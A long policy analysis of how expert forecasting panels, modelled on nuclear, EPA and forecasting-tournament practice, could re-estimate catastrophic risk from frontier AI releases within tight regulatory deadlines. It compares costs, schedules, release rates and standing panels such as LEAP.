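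Writing the test questions would probably be the harder part, because it requires finding facts about AI risk that are already known but that specialists can't simply remember or look up.

Regulators disagree about whether weighting experts by performance is worth the effort. EFSA's training includes Cooke's method, which uses such weights, but the goal at SSHAC's Level 4 is to weight experts equally. Kevin Coppersmith, who worked on both the NRC and the Geological Survey reports, described scoring experts as irrelevant to the SSHAC process. A panel that skips performance weights would therefore have reputable precedent.

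### What to cut when time is short

*The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)'s Approaches to Providing Guidance on Uncertainty*, a 2017 conference abstract on EFSA's draft guidance, advises assessors to start at a level that suits the question and refine the analysis as far as needed or as time allows. In an emergency, they may shorten or omit some steps. In a related opinion, EFSA defines uncertainty as the limits of what assessors know within the time and resources they have. A hurried estimate can therefore be legitimate if the assessors include the effects of haste in the uncertainty they report.

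EFSA can also save time by using its existing working groups, which should avoid much of the recruiting that takes EPA months. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024) describes courses that taught EFSA's staff and experts a semi-formal method alongside the three standard ones. An existing working group can use any of these four methods.

EPA is stricter. It accepts that alternatives to face-to-face interviews can save money, but says that removing the steps that control bias to save time or money would generally be a mistake, and that an agency that can't afford a sound elicitation should consider another method. The two positions are still fairly close, because EPA also says that how much a loss of quality matters depends on how the result will be used.

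Hanks and colleagues propose shortening the gaps in Level 4 studies without changing their content. They recommend fixing the whole schedule with the experts' help before the study starts, and compiling data and preliminary calculations in advance. At one of the workshops behind their report, Coppersmith called for serious thought about Level 4 studies that take less than a year. His co-author Norman Abrahamson objected that if the organisers do more of the work beforehand, they will anchor the experts, who will stick too closely to the first numbers they see.

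Anchoring is a particular danger in a re-estimate because the developer has already published or submitted a risk estimate. The NRC advises study leaders to show early results only in relative terms, so that experts can see which assumptions matter without learning the actual level of hazard. An AI regulator could similarly give the panel the developer's test results but withhold the developer's risk estimate until panelists have submitted their first private forecasts. This would take no extra time, but it won't work if the estimate is already public.

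Hanks and colleagues also recommend dropping the written record of experts' interim assessments, because people who have spent time justifying an early view may be reluctant to change it. That advice makes sense for complicated earthquake models, but a forecasting panel should still save its first private estimates, since storing a number takes almost no effort and participants needn't write a long defence of it.

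### Matching effort to the stakes

The agencies pay for the most rigorous study only in some cases. To choose a SSHAC level, the sponsor considers how much the issue affects the final result, how uncertain it is, how sharply specialists disagree, how concerned the public is and how much money is available. A cheap study is usually enough for an ordinary building, while a new nuclear plant in an area with complicated geology would justify a Level 3 study. Hanks and colleagues recommend that the sponsor choose the level together with the regulator, to avoid paying for a study that the regulator then considers inadequate.

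Air pollution rules show why EPA might pay for an elicitation at the top of its cost range. *Expert Judgment Assessment of The Mortality Impact*, a multiyear study of deaths from fine particles, reports that reductions in mortality make up as much as 90% of the monetary benefits in EPA's analyses of proposed air rules. Under the white paper's definition, a regulatory decision is major if its impact exceeds $100 million, so even a $2 million elicitation would cost less than 2% of a major decision's impact.

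A sponsor can also upgrade a cheap study without paying for all of Level 3. NRC lists several additions to Level 2, including a larger team, a workshop with outside experts, a workshop on the draft model, and reviewers who sit in on working meetings. Each takes time and money. The original study must still be sound. NRC does not count every modest study as Level 1, and EPA warns that an elicitation designed for internal planning may be unsuitable for a regulatory decision.

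The example regulator could cut its spending by about half if it reserved full panels for four of its 20 releases. Full panels for all 20, at $130,000 each, would cost $2.6 million a year. Using a small team and two reviewers for the other 16, at a hypothetical $50,000 each, would bring the total down to $1.32 million. The savings depend on choosing the right four. If the regulator relies on the developer's own risk estimate to choose them, it lets the developer decide how closely its releases are checked. It would be safer to require a full panel when a release has new capabilities or the reviewers disagree.

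A 30-day limit also makes it difficult to switch from the small team to a full panel partway through. If the small team finds a serious problem after ten days, 20 days remain, but the hypothetical panel takes 35 even with its participants already under contract. A full panel ordered on the first day would still miss the deadline by five days, so the regulator would need a faster panel or the power to extend the deadline.

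### How long the estimate stays useful

Earthquake studies can take years because their results stay in use for a long time. The study of earthquake sources that began in 2008 was meant to replace a 1986 model, which would have been 24 years old by the study's planned completion in 2010. A hypothetical $1 million study that stays in use for 24 years costs about $42,000 per year of use. The same study for an AI model that its developer replaces after six months would cost $2 million per year of use.

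At EPA's prices, re-estimates for 20 releases a year would cost $4 million to $40 million. A government that considered the risk serious enough could pay that. But even with the money, preparation would take at least seven months by EPA's figures, and the model might no longer be in use by then.

Earthquake specialists can avoid starting again for each site. They can build a regional model that many plants share, then adapt it to one site with a Level 2 or Level 3 study. When new evidence appears, NRC first calls for a Level 1 study and compares its results with the old ones. The owner may then keep the old study, revise one part of it, or replace it. A small team could check in the same way whether a new AI model's test results undermine the last panel's reasoning. However, the ground under a nuclear plant changes very little between studies, while a new AI model may be able to do things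 the last panel never considered, so the team would have to look for new abilities as well as changes in the old scores.

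## Whether a panel can finish before the next model is released

A six-week forecasting panel can usually finish before a given developer releases its next major model, though another company will often have released one in the meantime. A panel on XPT's schedule could not, because at the recent pace a single developer could release about six newer models between the panel's first forecast and its report.

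### How often new models arrive

METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, keeps a log called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers most of the large developers and lists the day METR added each model's measurement. A measurement can follow a model's release by some time, so these are not release dates. METR also skips some models because its capacity is limited. The table covers the log from July 2025 to May 2026. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.

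| Developer | Models, with the date METR added each | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b (6 August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November), GPT-5.2 (4 February 2026), GPT-5.3-Codex (20 February), GPT-5.4 (10 April) | 63 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 (6 August 2025), Sonnet 4.5 (30 September), Opus 4.5 (19 December), Opus 4.6 (20 February 2026), Mythos Preview (8 May) | 70 days |
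| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (3 February 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro (15 April) | 71 days (one gap) |
| xAI | Grok-4 (20 July 2025) | — |
| Moonshot AI (open-weight) | Kimi K2 Thinking (19 November 2025) | — |
| All developers | 15 models | 26.5 days |

Fifteen models in just under ten months is a rate of about 18 a year, so the example regulator's 20 releases a year is realistic. The true rate was probably higher, because METR names three recent models it had not measured, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. Including the first two would shorten the gaps between releases for Anthropic and OpenAI.

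If a regulator had started the hypothetical 42-day panel on each of these dates, the panel would have finished before the same developer released its next model in eight of nine cases. But at OpenAI's median gap of 63 days, the regulator would have had the panel's figure for only three weeks before a newer model arrived. With a 30-day panel, it would have had about a month.

Across the whole field, five of the ten gaps between releases were shorter than 30 days. Another company's release can also change the answer to a panel's question. If a rival releases an equally capable model while participants are still forecasting, attackers could get the same help from that model, and the first model may add less risk than participants assumed when they started.

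Releases also bunch together. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced both models on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A regulator would have to decide whether to count them as one release or two. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces, which suggests two estimates. A panel could use much of the same evidence for both.

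Release schedules can also slip. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A regulator that had timed a panel for the October release would have gained several weeks, but the model released in November was a different one.

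### What the law requires before a release

The best-known rules now in effect don't guarantee an outside panel time to finish before a model is released. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires a large developer to publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, before or when it deploys the model. For internal use, the developer must send summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Its staff can start using a model long before any outsider has estimated the risk.

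*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. A re-estimate would be one way to check those claims, but under SB 53's timetable it would normally arrive after the public had started using the model. That is too late to prevent an open-weight model from spreading, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

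The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, leaves a panel little more time. A signatory must give the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the European market. In some cases, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days after that date if the developer supplies an interim version first. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report at least every six months. These updates suit a panel much better than the first report, since a 42-day panel fits easily between two of them. However, the developer may have released two or three newer models by the time an update is due.

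Both sets of rules leave the choice of method largely open. Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. SB 53 does set a threshold of harm for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a panel could use it to save some of the time it would spend writing questions.

Congress may eventually give panels more time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals pending in early December 2026. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators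 inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Required before release | Days guaranteed to an outside panel | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Developer publishes a report, possibly on the same day | 0 | Can begin earlier, with regular risk summaries to the state |
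| EU Code of Practice | In effect for signatories | Developer submits a report, possibly on the same day | 0 | Can begin before the report is due |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Government approval | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests against federal safety standards | — | Tests come first |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | No binding federal safety standards | — | — |

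Hashim and colleagues mention no fixed review period for any of the three proposals, hence the dashes. Under SB 53, a slow panel produces a late figure but doesn't delay anyone. Under a licensing law, every extra day of forecasting could delay a product, and the regulator would come under pressure to cut the panel short. If the law allowed 30 days for the whole review, government testing would also have to fit into that time.

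*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act from July, says that version instead called for an annual independent audit of developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. An auditor would have plenty of time to run a panel. But at OpenAI's median gap of 63 days between releases, each audit would cover about six models, most of them already replaced by newer ones.

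These rules could still change. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also have overridden state AI laws, possibly including SB 53's reporting duties. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The auditors' findings could be useful evidence for a panel, but the auditors may also be the same scarce specialists a regulator would want to recruit as participants.

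### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

METR's time horizon, a measure of AI capability, gives a rough idea of how much can change while a panel is at work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the best models had time horizons of about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

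If that trend continues for *t* months, the time horizon of the best models grows by this factor:

Growth = 2^(t / 3.6)

The table applies the formula to several schedules. The XPT rows show what would happen if a panel followed the XPT's schedule today, not how fast AI was improving in 2022.

| Interval | Months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day re-estimate | 1.0 | 1.2-fold |
| Hypothetical 42-day panel | 1.4 | 1.3-fold |
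| XPT's fielding period | 5 | 2.6-fold |
| XPT's last forecast to its report | 8.3 | 4.9-fold |
| XPT's first forecast to its report | 13 | 12-fold |
| Delay before most SAFE AI Act measures begin | 18 | 32-fold |

A forecast starts to go out of date once participants stop seeing new evidence, so the months XPT's organisers spent on definitions did not make its forecasts more out of date. A regulator that took the figures as soon as forecasting closed would also avoid the 4.9-fold growth shown in the fourth row.

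Even as the field advances, a re-estimate for a model released in June may still be right about that model in December, if nobody has given it better tools and attackers and defenders behave as before. The danger is that officials will apply the June estimate to a model released in December, which on this trend could complete tasks about three times as long as the June model could.

The time horizon measures capability, not risk. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets can defend themselves. Suppose an attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 50%, 50% and 2%, so that the whole attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. A new model that raises the first two probabilities to 90% makes success about three times as likely, while one that raises only the last, to 20%, makes it ten times as likely.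 If defenders use the same model to make the last step harder, the risk could fall. A regulator therefore can't tell from a twelvefold longer time horizon whether to multiply an old risk estimate by 12, multiply it by 2 or leave it unchanged.

METR also warns that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Such tasks are reasonably close to some kinds of cyberattack but much further from a biological attack, where someone has to obtain materials and do laboratory work.

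Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

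The doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete tasks and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. If the 3.6-month figure is off by up to 10% in either direction, growth over 13 months is between 10-fold and 16-fold. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time.

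*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that the benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. It compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. If Naam is right, estimates of risk may stay useful for longer than the table implies.

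The choice between a slow panel and a fast one doesn't depend much on which side of this argument is right. If capability doubled every 7.2 months, half as fast as METR found, it would still grow about 3.5-fold during XPT's 13 months. Over 30 days it would grow by 10%, compared with 21% at METR's rate. Participants are unlikely to know the risk precisely enough for a 10% or 21% change in capability to matter.

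### How many panels would run at once

The example regulator has 20 releases a year and 30 days for each, counting from the day the developer submits its own risk estimate. Little's law, a result from the study of queues, gives the average number of panels that would be in progress:

Panels in progress = releases per year × duration of each panel in years

If each of 20 releases in a year gets a 30-day panel, the panels take 600 panel-days in total. Dividing by 365 gives an average of about 1.6 panels running at once, whether the releases are evenly spaced or bunched together.

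| Duration of each panel | Average number in progress |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.6 |
| 42 days (hypothetical panel) | 2.3 |
| 7 months (EPA's shortest preparation alone) | 12 |
| 13 months (XPT, first forecast to report) | 22 |
| 24 months (XPT, application to report) | 40 |

At XPT's pace and cost, the regulator would have about 22 panels in progress and spend $11.4 million a year. Recruiting participants would probably be harder than funding the panels. Forecasting took five of XPT's 13 months, so about eight of the 22 panels would be forecasting at any moment. If each of those panels had as many participants as XPT and nobody served on two at once, they would need about 1,400 people, including about 225 AI experts.

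Running each panel for 30 days reduces the average number open at once to fewer than two, but a regulator with only enough staff for two panels would still miss many deadlines. If releases came at random times, four or more panels would be open on about 8% of days, or about a month each year.

With 20 releases a year, one team of facilitators that can run only one panel at a time would fall behind, because it could finish only 12 panels a year. After the first year about eight releases would be waiting, and the newest would wait nearly eight months before its panel started. A second team would raise capacity to 24 panels a year, but if releases came at random times, more than half would still arrive while both teams were busy. If a panel takes the full 30 days, any wait means a missed deadline. The regulator would need about four teams to reduce the share of releases that wait to roughly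 one in ten, and on average more than half of those teams would be idle.

Finishing early is another way to create some slack. If each panel took 25 days, a release could wait five days for a free team and still meet the deadline. The regulator could also let facilitators run two panels at once, since they have some free days in weeks when participants forecast alone. That might work well for similar models, but a facilitator following two discussions may miss typing errors that facilitators are meant to catch.

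### Ways to gain time

A regulator would not need a new panel for each of the 20 releases, since a small team could review the more modest updates. The time horizon could help identify those updates. A regulator could require a new panel whenever the time horizon had doubled since the last model that had one. At METR's rate, a developer that releases a model every 63 days would lengthen its time horizon by about 49% with each release, so every second release would need a full panel. That would be about 10 panels a year, and if each took 30 days, fewer than one would be in progress on average.

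The regulator would have to compare each new model with the last one that had a full panel. If it compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, a developer could keep releasing models without ever reaching the threshold, even though three successive 49% increases would more than triple the time horizon. The regulator would also need triggers besides the time horizon, because a model might become much better at giving laboratory advice, for example, without getting much better at software tasks.

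Some questions concern the whole field, and their answers change more slowly than the models do. The number of groups that want to carry out a biological attack, for example, doesn't jump each time a company releases a model. A panel could answer such questions less often and spend its 30 days on what is new about the release. But it is uncertain how long the older answers stay valid. Jackson and colleagues note that attackers and defenders both change their practices from month to month, while most risk models describe an attack at one moment against fixed defences. One remedy is to update the risk models frequently, but participants in their workshop feared that the people who build risk models and test AI systems have too few resources to keep up.

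The other way to gain time is to start before the 30 days begin. Recruiting, contracting and much of the question writing do not depend on the new model. If the regulator finished this work in advance, the hypothetical panel would take 25 days instead of 42, five days under the limit.

This plan works only if participants have evidence to read on the first day. METR reports that one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. Its staff first get access to the model and try it on a small set of tasks, then run it six times on each task in a larger set. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but equipment failures and faulty tasks often force restarts. Reviewers then check whether the model cheated. If this work took two weeks and started only when the developer submitted its risk estimate, the panel would finish on day 39. To meet the deadline, outside testers would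 need access at least nine days before the developer's submission.

A panel could also save a lot of time by starting with the developer's own test results and receiving the independent ones later. With a briefing on day 1 and first estimates on days 2 to 8, independent results that arrived on day 14 would come near the end of the discussion, just before participants revised their forecasts. But participants would form their first opinions from evidence the developer had selected, and the independent results might not change their minds as much as they should.

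An early start can waste money. If a regulator had begun a $130,000 panel on GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it would have paid for an estimate of a model that OpenAI never released. Some of the work might have carried over to GPT-6.2 Astra, though a model that failed its developer's tests and one that passed them may differ in the behaviour the panel is assessing. For the regulator, an occasional wasted panel is probably better than waiting for a firm release date each time.

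Early access also comes with restrictions on what outsiders can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It appeared on 5 November, days after the month ended, so outsiders with good access can report quickly, although METR may have started well before October. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers.

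A panel that relied on a developer's confidential results could give the regulator a forecast in time but be unable to publish most of its reasons. Officials might accept this if they could read the full reasoning themselves, but outside experts, who might be the first to notice a mistake, could not check it. The regulator should therefore agree with the developer, before anyone sees the results, on how much of the panel's reasoning it may publish and when it may publish the rest.

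## Keeping a standing panel under contract

A standing panel is a group that an organiser recruits and contracts in advance and then questions repeatedly. Recruiting and contracting take 17 of the hypothetical panel's 42 days. An agency with procurement rules like EPA's would save far more time with a standing panel, because awarding a contract and then recruiting and vetting the experts can take five to ten months.

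Training and platform set-up also become occasional jobs, because participants only have to learn the software and the answer format once. For every release, someone still has to write questions about the new model, turn its test results into a readable dossier, brief the participants and analyse their answers. A template helps with the writing, since a question about attacks that kill more than 50 people needs few changes from one model to the next. If the questions are also ready, the hypothetical panel takes 25 days.

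### How LEAP works

The best-documented standing panel on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to survey the same people about once a month for three years. In the first three surveys, or waves, 339 experts took part at least once, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

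The experts work in computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy. FRI found most of them by stated rules, such as listing the most-cited authors on AI and the people credited with building leading models. This is close to what Karger wished XPT had done. FRI also asked participants to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

Of the 4,013 experts on FRI's lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. The rate was 11% for policy researchers but only 3.5% for people in industry. (The other 59 experts presumably came through recommendations and smaller sources.) Superforecasters were much easier to recruit, and about 60 of the 67 invited joined. At LEAP's overall 7% rate for experts, a regulator that wanted 40 experts would have to approach about 570.

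Each wave has five or six questions. Participants give written reasons for their answers but work alone, without discussion, partly because debate in XPT had settled so little. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90. These times are probably underestimates, because the timer stopped whenever someone left the survey page, even to look something up. Experts and superforecasters wrote about 600,000 words in three waves, and one person could read each wave's share in about 13 hours.

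By that timer, the median expert spent seven to nine minutes on each question. That isn't long enough to study a new model's test results, so a re-estimate would need much longer surveys than LEAP's. But LEAP has asked about risks that a regulator cares about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports Wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, the median expert's figure for 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. These forecasts are about AI as a whole, and a regulator would still need to know how much one model adds to the risk.

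### What LEAP costs

An expert who completes 12 waves in a year receives $2,000, or about $167 a wave. A superforecaster receives half as much, and a member of the public receives $8 a wave. At the median time each group takes to complete a wave, experts earn about $227 an hour and superforecasters about $56. FRI also gives prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued reasons.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel, or about $44,600 a month. The full cost is probably much higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, whose pay would have come to about $59,000 for that wave. The waves have been about 38 days apart on average, so two years of pay at that turnout would come to about $1.14 million, which is more than the whole grant and doesn't include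 staff, software or prizes.

Other money must therefore cover part of the work, unless turnout has fallen substantially. Murphy and colleagues also thank a private donor, Craig Falls. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $10.08 million over three years for FRI's forecasting research, some of which may support LEAP. Eleven of the white paper's 23 authors worked at FRI. If LEAP needed only three full-time-equivalent staff, at a hypothetical $150,000 a year each, they would add $37,500 a month and bring the cost of a monthly wave to about $97,000. A regulator should plan around a figure like this rather than the $44,600.

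Grants for one-off projects give some idea of what the alternative to a standing panel costs. Open Philanthropy recommended $125,000 for a three-month FRI project on red-line evaluations, which test whether a model has reached a predefined level of danger. This is close to the hypothetical panel's $130,000, though the project had about twice as long. Open Philanthropy later gave $358,850 to another project on a similar subject, so the smaller grant may not be typical.

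### LEAP's calendar

The table gives the known dates of LEAP's waves, with dashes for missing ones.

| Wave | Survey open | Days open | Report published | Days from opening to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June to August 2025 | — | 10 November 2025 | — |
| 2 | 18 August to 15 September 2025 | 28 | 10 November 2025 | 84 |
| 3 | — | — | 10 November 2025 | — |
| 4 | 20 November to 20 December 2025 | 30 | — | — |
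| 5 | — | — | 23 February 2026 | — |
| 8 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | 21 | 2 June 2026 | 43 |
| 9 | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | 22 | — | — |
| 10 | 16 June to 7 July 2026 | 21 | — | — |

LEAP got faster with practice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports Wave 10, which opened four weeks after Wave 9. Wave 9 had opened about four weeks after Wave 8. FRI published Wave 8 in about half the time it had needed for Wave 2. Even so, 43 days is too long for the example regulator. The regulator could have taken the medians when the survey closed on day 21, and could probably have closed the survey sooner. Three weeks is a long time to allow for 44 minutes of work, though busy people may be more willing to join a panel that gives them that long.

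The evidence can also change during a long survey window. In Wave 8, FRI asked for the longest software task that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Only people who answered in those last three days could have known this. A regulator should record when each forecast arrives and, if important evidence comes in late, ask earlier participants whether they want to change their answers.

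Some forecasts went out of date almost at once. In Wave 4, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out that this was a smaller advance than it looked, because the test had only 15 problems and earlier models had together already solved three, compared with GPT-5.2's five.

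### A question that participants misread

In Wave 1, participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They then predicted what percentage of LEAP's panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23%. FRI first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different quantity.

The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the forecaster expects 85% of panelists to pick "rapid", and if it doesn't, 20%. FRI scores such answers by squared error, so the best answer is the weighted average:

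0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

On the same assumptions, someone who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance.

Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, caught the mistake, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer there, analyzed it and discussed it with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, which is understandable because it ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the three scenarios. FRI corrected the wording in the white paper and its launch post. But nobody can correct the answers, since some participants probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others a share of the panel.

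FRI asked about a vote of the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, while a vote gives a definite result to score. Karger also argued that the expected view of the whole panel is more useful than the view of one stubborn member. titotal accepted that scoring matters but thought FRI should have first asked for each person's own probability, then added separate questions about the panel for scoring. That seems right for a re-estimate too, because the regulator needs to know what each participant believes about the risk and can test accuracy with other questions.

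Haste does not fully explain the error, since it occurred in the first wave and XPT had ambiguous questions even after six months of drafting. But the monthly cycle did reduce the chance of catching it early, because FRI had finished two more waves before outsiders saw the results of the first. Participants read a Wave 3 question about AI in schools in opposite ways, so FRI dropped it. FRI also told participants that AI assisted 2% of US working hours, a figure from an early draft of a study whose later version implied about 4%. Everyone on a standing panel sees the same background material, so a wrong number in it can push all the forecasts in the same direction.

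A short trial would probably catch many of these problems. The organiser could ask five panelists who won't forecast that month to restate each question in their own words. Because the panelists are already under contract, this might take two days.

Quickly published results can also omit caveats. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticises FRI's blog post on Wave 5 for calling superforecasters the most bullish group on automated forecasting without including the full report's explanation that many of them thought the benchmark favoured machines. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the caveat was in FRI's own report. An official who reads only the summary of a re-estimate could be misled in the same way.

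### Groups that answer in days

Some standing groups work much faster than LEAP. Sentinel, a small team that watches for global catastrophes, publishes every week. *Global Risks Weekly Roundup #16/2026* (Sempere, 2026), published on 20 April, was the sixteenth issue in about sixteen weeks. It covered the US seizure of an Iranian cargo ship and estimates about cyberattacks. A team like this could give a regulator a provisional figure within days of a release, but it would have little time to study the technical evidence, and a small team may not include a specialist in, say, laboratory biology.

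Good Judgment offers forecasts by its superforecasters to governments, charities and companies, and the Swift Centre in Britain also forecasts on commission. A regulator that hired either one would buy access to a standing group that someone else maintains. It should ask for the price per question and per update, and whether that price includes domain experts.

RAND ran a much larger and more open platform. Over seven seasons, RAND and the two university programmes that preceded it collected 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people on 409 questions, or about 490 forecasts per question. The platform has closed, leaving only a read-only archive. Any regulator that relies on an outside group could lose its panel in the same way, so the contract should at least give the regulator the forecasts, the written reasons and each person's accuracy record.

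The UK government instead uses Cosmic Bazaar, an internal platform on which officials make the forecasts. Officials already work under secrecy rules, which should make confidential results easier to share, but few are likely to be specialists in frontier AI.

### Updating, habit and dropout

Questioning forecasters repeatedly may make their forecasts more accurate. In Tetlock's geopolitical tournaments, people who updated their forecasts often and in small steps tended to be more accurate than people who made rare, large changes. But careful forecasters may simply update more often, in which case making everyone update monthly would help less than this correlation suggests. The tournament questions also had steady news and answers within months, and a catastrophe forecast may get neither.

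LEAP does not yet provide a test, because it plans to repeat its recurring questions only once a year. The first repeated question, in Wave 8, was how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies. Over nine months, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. They may have had good reasons for changing so little, or may have repeated themselves out of habit. A regulator could find out which by adding a few newcomers to each wave and comparing their answers with those of the regulars.

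Retention has been fairly good. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% fewer experts completed Wave 2 than Wave 1, and that a further 4% were missing from Wave 3. The 23% figure looks slightly too high, because 277 experts answered Wave 2 and only 339 answered any of the three waves, so the drop was at most about 18%. In total, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8. At most 60 of them were superforecasters, so at least 204 experts, or 60% of the original 339, were still answering after nine months. XPT lost 51% of its experts in half that time. LEAP asks for much less work and pays experts far more per hour, which may account for most of the difference.

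Tired panellists may give careless answers before they quit. FRI excludes people who both average less than 15 minutes per survey and write fewer than ten words per explanation. Only two experts and 35 members of the public failed that test in the first three waves, but someone who spends 20 minutes copying last month's reasoning would pass it. An organiser could watch for explanations getting shorter and give those people a month off before they quit.

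Expertise can also go out of date. FRI chose many of its experts for papers and models from 2025 or earlier, and a specialist who has since moved into management may know less about the newest systems than a recent graduate. Replacing a quarter of the panel each year would help with this and with habituation, but the panel would lose some people whose accuracy records had just become long enough to be useful.

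### Confidentiality and conflicts of interest

Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem for a regulator's panel than for LEAP. Of LEAP's 76 industry experts, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and 21 more had ties to other leading AI companies or had worked on leading models. Excluding all 41 would remove only 12% of LEAP's experts but more than half of those in industry. Several LEAP panelists already skip questions on which they have inside information, so the people who know most about a question sometimes don't answer it.

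FRI also gives extra weight to employees of top AI laboratories, because they made up 18% of the people on its main lists but only 8% of those who responded. The weighting makes sense for a survey meant to represent the field, but in a re-estimate it would give more influence to people whose employers built the model or compete with its developer.

A regulator could have each panelist sign one confidentiality agreement at the start and then, for each release, a one-page declaration of any new jobs, shareholdings, grants or consulting work. The declarations might take a day, compared with a week for contracting in the hypothetical schedule. The organiser should show confidential results only to the roster for that release, since every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

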